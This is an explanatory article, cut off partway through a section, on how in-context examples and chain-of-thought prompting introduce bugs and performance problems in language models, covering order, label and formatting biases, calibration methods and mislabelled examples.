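# Bugs and performance problems caused by in-context examples and chain-of-thought prompting

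## How examples and written reasoning steer a model, and what counts as a bug

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, computes a probability for every next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Retraining takes time and money, so most people who build products on a language model change the prompt instead of the weights.

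Two standard ways to steer a model are in-context learning and chain of thought. In-context learning means putting examples in the prompt, each with an input and the output the developer wants. Chain of thought means having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Both usually improve the answers but can also make them worse in ways nobody intended, and it is often hard to tell whether the model or the developer is at fault.

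### Examples in the prompt

Take a shop that wants to sort customer messages into "refund", for people who want money back, and "other". The plainest prompt is an instruction followed by the message:

```
Label the message "refund" or "other".

Message: You charged me twice for one lamp. Please put this right.
Label:
```

This is zero-shot prompting, because the prompt contains no examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful:

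```
Label the message "refund" or "other".

Message: I want a refund for this kettle.
Label: refund

Message: What time do you open on Sunday?
Label: other

Message: You charged me twice for one lamp. Please put this right.
Label:
```

Many-shot prompts work the same way with dozens to thousands of examples.

Given examples D and a new message x, the model computes p(y | x, D), the probability of each label y. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds the weights θ to this notation, which shows how in-context learning differs from ordinary training. Fine-tuning on D changes θ into new weights θ′, after which D no longer has to be in the prompt, whereas in-context learning leaves θ unchanged and keeps D in the prompt.

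Prompting with examples became famous with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested the model without updating its weights, typically with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, which was 10 to 100. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The paper left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a task it saw in training. That question is still interesting, though GPT-3 is long obsolete.

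Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical account that leans towards recognition and treats a prompt as evidence about which task the user has in mind. A bare instruction may fit several tasks, and examples shift the probability towards the intended one. An earlier theory implied that examples always reduce this ambiguity, but they point out that this does not match what people observe. They explain the mismatch by arguing that some tasks start out far more probable than others, so examples have to clear a threshold before they help.

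None of this leaves a trace in the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describes in-context learning as learning but not training: the weights stay the same, so whatever the model picked up is gone by the next call unless the developer sends the examples again. A faulty example therefore does its damage on every call that includes it, and stops when the developer deletes it. The textbook also calls the method brittle, since success depends on the wording of the prompt and on the choice of examples. (A correction called calibration tries to remove some of the resulting bias.)

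### Reasoning before the answer

For a chain-of-thought prompt, the shop's developer adds a line of reasoning to each example:

```
Label the message "refund" or "other".

Message: I want a refund for this kettle.
Reasoning: The customer bought a kettle and wants the money back.
Label: refund

Message: What time do you open on Sunday?
Reasoning: The customer is asking about opening hours.
Label: other

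Message: You charged me twice for one lamp. Please put this right.
Reasoning:
```

The model now writes a reasoning trace, z, and only then a label. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, write this as a product of two probabilities, p(z | x) for the trace and p(y | x, z) for the answer. With examples in the prompt, D appears in both:

$$p(z, y \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

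Many different traces can lead to the same label, so the overall probability of a label is a sum over all of them:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

The capital P follows Zhou and colleagues, who use it to distinguish this quantity from p(y | x), the probability that the model gives the same answer without reasoning first. The two can differ a lot, even though the weights are identical.

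To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose the model writes one of only two traces about the lamp. With probability 0.4 it writes "the customer paid too much and wants the difference back", after which it picks "refund" 95% of the time. With probability 0.6 it writes "the message does not mention a refund", after which it picks "refund" 10% of the time. The total probability of "refund" is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44, so the model mislabels this refund request 56% of the time. Most of these errors follow the second trace, after which the model picks the wrong label 90% of the time.

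In practice, nobody can sum over every possible trace. Dohan and colleagues note that the usual shortcut is to generate a single trace and take the answer that follows it. Self-consistency uses more compute, sampling several traces and taking the most common answer.

*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that going through z helps because it may be hard to learn to get from question to answer directly, while the steps from question to z and from z to answer are each easier. Jiao and colleagues reach a similar view from their theory, in which worked examples get the model to split a problem into subtasks that it mastered during pretraining.

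Experiments support this too, though they are old. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the prompt format above, in which each example has an input, a chain of thought and an output. They also tested variants of it. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no intermediate text. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary few-shot prompting, so on those models the benefit seems to have come from meaningful text before the answer, as the two-step formula would suggest. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than without them, and on one-step arithmetic problems the effect was tiny or negative.

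Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that worked examples were not strictly necessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the question and collected the trace. They then sent the question and trace back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so the two steps of the formula became two separate calls. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 10.4% zero-shot and 15.6% with eight examples without reasoning. It scored 40.7% with the added sentence and 48.7% with eight worked examples. But on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

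### From a prompting trick to a default

In 2022, users had to ask a model for a chain of thought. Developers now train reasoning models, which write a long one without being asked. Zhou and colleagues describe two main ways to train them: fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning, which typically rewards the model when a checker confirms its answer.

This is normal among current frontier models. According to Anthropic, "thinking" is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and a request to disable it returns an error. Developers can set the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Fable 5.2 has five levels and defaults to high. OpenAI offers a similar setting, with values that range from "none" to "max" depending on the model. Effort is only a guide. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model still determines for each request whether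 to reason and for how long. Tinfoil, a hosting company, lists the open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as always reasoning.

The default reasoning effort is "none" for GPT-5.1 and "medium" for earlier models, according to Microsoft's reference page *ReasoningEffort type*. A developer who never set the effort and moved a program from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have turned reasoning off without changing the prompt.

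The change also affects what researchers can measure. The 2022 experiments compared a chain of thought with direct answering, but that setting can't force direct answering on Fable 5.2, so the closest available comparison is between levels of effort. The formula still holds. The model now writes z mostly because of training, but any examples in the prompt still condition both the trace and the answer.

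### Performance issues and unintended bugs

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) offers terms for sorting the failures. It divides the construction of a model into pre-training, adaptation tuning (training it to follow instructions and respect human values) and "utilisation improvement", which includes in-context learning and chain of thought. This classification still fits examples in a prompt, but it is out of date for chain of thought, because developers of reasoning models now train them to reason this way before any customer writes a prompt.

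The survey separates performance issues from unintended bugs. A performance issue is a factual or reasoning error that comes from the limits of the model. In August 2023, Huang and colleagues asked five chatbots a puzzle: Adam's wife is Eve and Adam's daughter is Alice, so who is Alice to Eve? Four answered "granddaughter", and only GPT-4 got it right. An unintended bug is a fault that developers introduce without noticing and could fix. The survey's examples are biased training data and a flaw in a software library that let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories. Neither example involves a prompt, but mistakes in prompts also fit the category, because developers make them without noticing and can correct them in minutes.

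The survey doesn't clearly separate bugs from inherent weaknesses, though. Huang and colleagues count bias as a bug because better training data could resolve it, but they also expect more data to gradually reduce models' inherent weaknesses. It seems more useful to ask who can remove a fault and what they would have to change.

Even then, some cases remain unclear, such as the shop's few-shot prompt. Its only "refund" example contains the word "refund", and its only "other" example does not. Two rules fit these examples equally well: label a message "refund" if the customer wants money back, or if the word "refund" appears. The message about the lamp separates the two rules, since the customer wants money back but never uses the word. If the model answers "other", the error looks in the log like a simple failure of comprehension, which would be a performance issue, but the developer's choice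 of example may have caused it.

Suppose the developer replaces the example with "This kettle leaks and I'd like my money back", and the probability of the good trace rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If nothing else changes, the probability of the right label rises from 0.44 to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. With these invented figures, the error rate falls from 56% to 22%. The errors that disappeared can fairly be called a bug and those that remain a performance issue, though a better prompt might show that some of the remaining errors are also a bug. A stronger model might have labelled the message correctly even with the original example, and the bug in the prompt would then have gone unnoticed.

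Faults in the harness, the software around the model, are usually easier to classify. If the model writes "not other but refund" and the shop's code takes the first label it finds, the code records "other" even though the model answered correctly. Research code often uses such rules too. Kojima and colleagues had their program take the first number in an arithmetic answer, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375.

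### Percentage points and flips

The repaired prompt handles the lamp better. Whether it is better overall is a separate matter, and the usual way to find out is to run both prompts on a set of messages with known labels and compare accuracy. A rise from 80% to 82% is a rise of two percentage points. (Relative to the starting level it is 2.5%, which is why the unit matters.)

An average like this can conceal a lot of movement. A flip is a test item that passes under one prompt or setting and fails under another. Here is one way, again with invented numbers, for 1,000 messages to produce the two-point gain:

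| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt right** | 730 | 70 |
| **Old prompt wrong** | 90 | 110 |

The model got 800 messages right with the old prompt and 820 with the new one. With the new prompt, 90 results went from wrong to right and 70 went from right to wrong, so 160 results changed for a net gain of 20. The same two accuracies could result from as few as 20 changes or as many as 380, and hundreds of results could change even if accuracy stayed the same.

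The 70 newly wrong messages may matter more to the shop than the average. If they are scattered at random, the new prompt is probably an acceptable trade-off. But if most of them come from customers reporting a stolen card, the developer has fixed one bug and introduced a worse one, even though the average went up.

Huang and colleagues point out that a language model can give different outputs to identical inputs, so some flips have nothing to do with the prompt. Before interpreting the 160 flips, the developer needs to know how many messages flip between two runs of the old prompt, and needs a statistical test to compare the two counts. If 150 messages flip between runs of the old prompt, most of the changes in the table may be noise.

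## How the order, format and labels of examples bias the answer

The shop's few-shot prompt could also push the model towards labelling the lamp message "other" because the last example has that label and because "other" is a far more common word than "refund". Neither feature is related to what the customer wants. In 2021 models, such features could decide the answer, and newer models still show some of the same effects.

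### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 four film reviews with their labels and asked it to label other reviews as positive or negative. They kept the same four examples and tried every order. The accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version could range from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In another case, with two examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one came first.

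They traced this instability to three biases. One of them, majority label bias, is the tendency to give whichever label is most frequent among the examples. This bias explains why one example could be worse than none, because the model often repeated that example's label. On DBPedia, a benchmark with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The bias also affected tasks without fixed labels. When GPT-3 completed factual sentences after four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although the correct answer was one of those four only 24.7% of the time.

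Recency bias is the tendency to repeat answers from the end of the prompt, and it could outweigh the more common label in the examples. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to favor answers that occurred often in its pretraining data. DBPedia has the same number of test items for each topic, yet GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Developers can try to reduce this bias by renaming the labels.

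Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases together usually shift the probabilities in one direction. With one of their prompts, GPT-3 gave "positive" too high a probability on nearly every review. Raising the cutoff for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%, so the model's probabilities mostly separated good reviews from bad ones, but the 0.5 cutoff was too low.

Majority label bias also appears in LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. The November 2026 study *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* reports that examples skewed towards acceptance made a judge accept far too much, while an equal skew towards rejection did little harm. The proposed explanation is that the judge was already lenient, so the skew towards acceptance added to its leniency while the skew towards rejection cancelled it. A developer who tested only the skew towards rejection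 would wrongly conclude that the judge had no label bias.

### How much the order matters

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, looked for a good order that developers could reuse. They tested all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Larger models varied less on some tasks, but the problem remained on others.

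No order worked well on every model. One that scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 scored 51.6% on the next size down. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3, the rankings of the 24 orders had a correlation of only 0.05. Lu and colleagues also compared the six possible label patterns, such as two positives followed by two negatives, and found no consistent ranking across models. This suggests recency bias is only part of the explanation, because a simple preference for the last label should favour similar patterns on every model.

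Those models are obsolete, and the effect is smaller now. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of reordering examples with that of replacing them. For each model and dataset they drew ten sets of examples and put each set into ten orders, which gave a grid of 100 prompts. They then measured accuracy on 500 test questions. Comparing prompts with the same examples isolates the effect of order, and comparing prompts with the same order isolates the effect of choice. (To make "the same order" meaningful for different examples, they first sorted every set alphabetically and then applied the same ten shuffles.)

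Across 15 models, accuracy had an average standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.25 points when only the examples changed. These figures are surprisingly close, given that developers usually put much more work into choosing examples than into ordering them. If the accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of two points means a gap of about six points between the best and worst of ten orders. That is far smaller than the nearly 40 points on GPT-3, but it is enough to make the worse of two prompts look better.

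The order of examples also affected reasoning models. Results from GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, varied slightly more with order (2.34 points) than with the choice of examples (1.98). The largest order effects, 3.6 and 2.9 points, came from two small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Some of this may be ordinary variation between identical runs, which is probably larger when a model writes a long reasoning trace. Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model.

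Examples seem to matter less to a model that reasons, though the evidence is indirect. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), models rated how difficult texts were to read. The first example per difficulty level improved the rank correlation with the correct levels by 0.080 when the models answered directly, but by only 0.016 when they reasoned natively. A model that gains less from an example may also pick up less of its bias, but the experiment did not measure that.

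The order of examples has little effect on some tasks. In the classification and regression tasks of *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), the standard deviation of the error measure across orders was about 11% of its average, which the paper treats as minor. Adding more examples also tends to reduce the effect of order in classification, though *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that it increases the effect when the examples contain worked reasoning.

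### Moving the whole block of examples

A developer can also keep the examples in the same order and move them all to another part of the prompt. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed the same five examples in four different positions and tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

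| Position of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6% |
| Start of the system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of the user's message, before the question | 68.7% |
| End of the user's message, after the question | 45.2% |

Scores did not differ significantly among the three positions before the question. Prompts with the examples after the question scored about 24 points lower than each of them. It is easy to introduce this bug in a harness, for instance when new code appends the examples to what the user typed.

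The 33.6% score without examples looks too low for models of this size, given that guessing would score 25%. The scoring program may have rejected many of the zero-shot answers because of their format. If so, the examples helped partly by showing the models how to format their answers.

Putting the examples before the question is a good default, but it has exceptions. On the GSM8K maths problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved on 88% of its answers with the examples after the question, but on only 21.5% with them at the start of the system prompt. Many answers can change without a matching change in accuracy. On news classification, moving the examples changed up to 45.5% of the answers from the smallest Qwen model.

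### Why the average can be neutral when single prompts are not

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, examined the internals of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts contained short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after a pleasant sentence and "bar" after a complaint. The relevant components are attention heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others.

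The process has three main steps. First, heads in the middle layers store the class of each example sentence (pleasant or complaint) at the label that follows it, a position Gao and Gao call a slot. Second, when the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety "reader" heads in later layers attend to slots with the same class and copy their labels. Third, about two dozen "brake" heads lower the probability of the most recent label.

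Other things being equal, the readers give the last slot about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much weight as the first. The brakes work against this recency bias. When Gao and Gao disabled them, the model favoured whichever label came last.

With both groups of heads active, shuffling twelve examples left the average result unchanged. But on half of the prompts, shuffling shifted the balance between the two labels by more than one nat (a unit of log-odds), enough to raise a label's probability from 50% to 73%. The two groups' effects cancel on average, but not on every prompt. A developer who uses a single fixed order can therefore have a skewed prompt even if a study that averages over many random orders finds no recency bias.

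These findings all come from small models choosing between two labels without written reasoning. In the one model Gao and Gao checked, the same heads still did the retrieval after instruction tuning, but the exact balance between readers and brakes may well differ in a frontier model.

### Contextual calibration

If a prompt mostly shifts the probabilities in one direction, a developer can measure the shift and undo it. Zhao and colleagues call this contextual calibration. It needs no labelled data beyond the examples already in the prompt.

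The developer keeps the prompt as it is but replaces the test input with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased prompt should give each label the same probability, since the input contains no evidence for either. With one of their two-example prompts, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The developer saves these probabilities and, for every real input x, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the calibrated probability q:

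$$q(y \mid x, D) = \frac{p(y \mid x, D)\,/\,p(y \mid \text{empty}, D)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, D)\,/\,p(y' \mid \text{empty}, D)}$$

Suppose the empty input gives 0.7 positive and 0.3 negative, and a real review gives 0.6 and 0.4:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Real review | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Real review divided by empty input | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.39 | 0.61 |

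Calibration changes the answer from positive to negative. The model gave "positive" a probability of 0.7 with no review and 0.6 with the review, so the review made "positive" less likely. With two labels, calibration moves the cutoff for "positive" from 0.5 to its probability for the empty input, here 0.7.

Calibration sometimes made GPT-3 much more accurate. With no examples in the prompt, it raised the 175-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News, a news classification benchmark. There was little left to gain where the model was already accurate, and with eight film reviews as examples, accuracy fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%. The improvement also depends on the choice of empty input. In a test with one film review as the example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with the word "the" as the empty input and 79.3% with a string of random letters.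 Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs to reduce this dependence.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method assumes an empty input should give equal probabilities. That is doubtful for the shop. If nine in ten messages are "other", a tilt towards "other" may be reasonable, and removing it could send too many messages to the refund team. *TriCalRAG* (2026) explains that batch calibration avoids empty inputs by estimating the bias from the model's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled messages. It can have the same problem, because a high average for "other" could come from a biased prompt or from a batch that really is 90% "other".

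Calibration also removes only part of the order effect. Lu and colleagues applied it to every order of two examples on the largest GPT-2. Accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely between orders, so a bad order must do more than shift the cutoff.

There are practical limits as well:

- Labels with several tokens need a correction for the whole label, and the standard method does not handle them well.
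- Free-form answers have no fixed list of labels to compare. Zhao and colleagues calibrated only the first token in such tasks, which made sense because the rest of the answer was then nearly certain. That won't work for a paragraph.
- Some systems pick new examples for every query, so the bias changes each time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that measuring it again for each query can be too expensive. With three empty inputs, every answer would take four model calls instead of one.
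- Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. A developer can still send the empty input fifty times and count the labels, which is a useful check for bias, but correcting individual answers this way would require many calls for each message.

Reasoning models pose a further problem for this correction, because one label usually has nearly all of the probability by the end of the reasoning trace. If "positive" has 0.99 after the trace, dividing by 0.7 and 0.3 still leaves it far more likely than the other label. Any bias has already entered through the trace, which the correction doesn't change.

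### Choosing an order or averaging over several

Another approach is to look for a good order. Lu and colleagues noticed that most bad orders produced very lopsided predictions, such as nearly every review coming out positive, and used this to rank orders without labelled test data. They had the model generate artificial inputs, ran every order on them and counted the predicted labels. They then computed the entropy of the counts, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

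$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here p_v is the share of inputs that receive label v. A split of 95% to 5% has an entropy of 0.20 and an even split has 0.69, so the method picks the order with the even split. This improved the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by an average of 13% relative to the starting level. Like calibration, the method would work badly for the shop if most of its messages really are "other".

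The entropy method no longer seems to help on newer models. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B across five classification benchmarks. With eight examples, it scored 72.63% on average, compared with 72.62% for a fixed order. It did not help with 4, 16 or 32 examples either.

The paper's own method, PLR, learns an order from labelled data. It gives each example a score that determines how likely the example is to appear early. PLR then samples a batch of orders, tests them, keeps the best ones and adjusts the scores so that similar orders become more likely. After several rounds, it chooses a final order using separate validation data. With eight examples, one version reached 75.78%, about three points above the fixed order. PLR also works on maths problems, where the entropy method fails because there is no fixed list of labels.

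A plain random search may be good enough for choosing the order of examples. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on a development set, a set of labelled questions kept separate from the test questions. For classification, the best of 16 to 32 orders came within 2% of the accuracy of the best order they could have picked using the test answers. About 250 development questions were enough, but the search still takes at least 4,000 model calls. The chosen order also doesn't carry over to other data, since the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another. After a change of model, the developer should probably search again.

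A developer can avoid searching for a good order by sending the same message with the examples in several orders, then averaging the label probabilities or taking the most common answer. With four examples, four rotations put every example in every position once. This takes four calls per message and reduces the effect of order, but it cannot fix a bias that all the orders share, such as one caused by having three "other" examples and only one "refund".

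An order-free variant splits one prompt with n examples into n parallel prompts with one example each, as an earlier paper titled *Order Matters* (2024) describes for models that process images as well as text. This removes the effect of order, but the model loses any information that appears only when it sees several examples together. With older models, the developer would also have had to watch for the tendency to repeat the label of a single example.

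### Formatting, and how much of its effect is scoring

The shop could write "MESSAGE - " instead of "Message: " without changing the prompt's meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) generated such variants systematically in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed capitalization, punctuation, spacing and option numbering, but kept the examples and their order fixed. They then measured the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

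Over 53 tasks, with ten random formats each, the median spread in accuracy across formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, on Llama-2-13B, was 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. Formatting could also change which model looked better. When either Llama-2-13B or the larger Llama-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommended reporting a range of accuracies over several formats instead of a single number.

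These models are old, but researchers still study small formatting changes. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varies only the character that separates one example from the next, and recommends different separators for different subjects. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) prove under their assumptions that an upper limit on the template's influence shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, unless the prompt attaches different wrong instructions to different examples. Sclar and colleagues still found large spreads with five examples. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the limit can be loose when there are only a few examples.

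In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. One common scoring method compares the probabilities of the option letters and ignores what the model would write. Another searches the output for an exact string. Both can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and compared such scoring with an LLM judge that was given the correct answer and checked whether the model's answer meant the same thing.

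On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On a maths benchmark whose scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, however, the program and the judge gave almost equally stable rankings.

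A missing space alone can cause a scoring failure. Many models treat "A" and " A" (with a space in front) as different tokens, so a program that looks up "A" reads the wrong probability if the model is about to write " A". *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found two models for which the options being compared had at most about 0.07% of the total probability. On all 64 test items, none of those options was among the five candidate tokens that the scoring program reads.

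So Hua and colleagues are probably right about much of the variation in average accuracy, but their objection does not cover everything Sclar and colleagues measured. In their templates, Hua and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions, the option labels and how they asked for an answer, whereas Sclar and colleagues changed the formatting around few-shot examples.

Average accuracy can also stay stable across templates while individual answers switch between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under all twelve templates. Correctness never changed on 73% of the questions, which they take as evidence of stability, but it varied between templates on the other 27%. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, correctness varied on 14% of the questions, even though average accuracy barely moved. The models always picked the most probable token, so random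 sampling does not explain these changes.

The judge may also be sensitive to its prompt, a problem that *JudgeSense* (2026) raises directly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two prompts with the same meaning on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7 of 10. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against a known solution. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that open-weight judges gave systematically different scores depending on whether they were asked for a rating from 1 to 5 or for "True" or "False". Inside the models, the judgement was fairly stable, but its conversion into the requested format was fragile.

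A correct answer in an unexpected form is a measurement error for someone comparing models and a harness bug for the shop. A more tolerant parser might fix the bug when reordering the examples would not.

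## How wrong, conflicting or unrepresentative examples mislead a model

Someone at the shop might mislabel the example "I want a refund for this kettle" as "other". Research has found that such mistakes can seriously harm the model's performance, depending on the task, although an earlier experiment, from 2022, suggested that they hardly matter.

### When the labels matter

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave language models 16 examples and replaced every label with a random choice from the possible labels. They tested six models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters, most of them on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Scores typically fell by only 0 to 5 points, and models usually still scored higher with randomly labeled examples than with none.

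Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered most of the models' scores by 3 to 16 points. With ordinary prompting, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels exist and how to format an answer. On this view, the model has already learned from pretraining which inputs go with which labels.

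Random labels are a mild test, though, because about half of them are right by chance when a task has two labels. There were also some exceptions to the averages, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a financial sentiment dataset.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran a harsher test. They flipped every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to 0%. With 16 examples per label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models barely changed their answers. A more capable model therefore isn't automatically safer from bad examples, because it is also better at learning from them.

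Training models to follow instructions made them less likely to follow wrong labels in their examples. When all the example labels were flipped, Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% against the correct labels, but the instruction-tuned versions did no worse than guessing. Jerry Wei and colleagues think this training makes a model rely more on what the label words normally mean.

Flipped labels also mislead small models. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that they usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reports that Llama-3.1-8B averaged 69.5% over eight tasks with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct examples and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. The paper's "override rate" is always zero, because it counts only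 answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible. The zero is therefore not evidence that small models cannot relearn what a label means, although the paper uses it as part of its argument for that claim. The accuracies are more informative. On film reviews, the model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 47.4%, so it followed the flipped examples about half the time.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They distinguish task recognition, where the model uses the examples to identify a task it learned in pretraining, from task learning, where it learns a new link between inputs and labels from the examples. They isolated recognition by using random labels, and learning by removing the instructions and replacing each label with an arbitrary number or letter. Across 16 datasets,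 accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased, while accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones.

A model that recognises a task can therefore ignore a bad label, at least if it doesn't learn too readily from the prompt, but a model that has to learn the task from the examples can't. If the shop uses "refund" in its ordinary sense, one wrong label may do little harm. But if the shop has a private rule that double charges count as "other" because the bank handles them, the model can't know this from pretraining, so a mislabelled example about a double charge corrupts the only evidence it has. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also supports the idea that the task matters as well as the size of the model. Even models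 with little more than a billion parameters learned consistently flipped answers on its tasks about understanding a supplied text.

Wrong labels also hurt current commercial systems. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested decision models, which are built for classification and estimate the probability of each possible label. For each input, a program picked the most similar examples from a labelled pool. When 30% of the pool had wrong but plausible labels, a model called Jev lost 7.0 points, and six others, including OpenAI's (which runs on gpt-6-luna), lost 12.6 on average. Four of those six did worse than they did with no examples.

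The pattern of errors also mattered. Jev lost 3.9 points when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 7.0 when they were easy to confuse with the right ones. It lost about 13 points more when the wrong labels were all the same wrong option than when they were spread over several, which looks like a form of majority label bias. For the shop, a colleague who consistently misunderstands one category is probably a bigger problem than one who makes occasional typing errors.

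### One bad example among eight

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied tasks that a model can solve only from the examples. In one, the model has to work out which operation a question mark stands for. A prompt of this kind might contain:

```
5 ? 4 = 9
2 ? 7 = 9
8 ? 3 = 5
6 ? 1 = 7
9 ? 2 =
```

The third example uses subtraction and three others use addition, so most of the examples point to 11. In the second task, the model has to infer the meaning of invented words, such as an adjective that means "purple" in most examples and "blue" in one.

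Without examples, four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters got 32% to 42% of the arithmetic problems right, close to the rate expected from guessing among three operations. They got at most 8% of the word problems right. With four to eight correct examples, they got between 69% and 100% right.

Corrupting a single example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 points in the worst case, on the arithmetic task. Accuracy still dropped with eight examples, even though the other seven agreed. The size of the drop also depended on the bad example's position, so the order effects described earlier can make the same mistake more or less harmful.

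On the arithmetic task, when an answer flipped from right to wrong, it used the corrupted example's operation 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. A random choice between the two wrong operations would have given about 50%.

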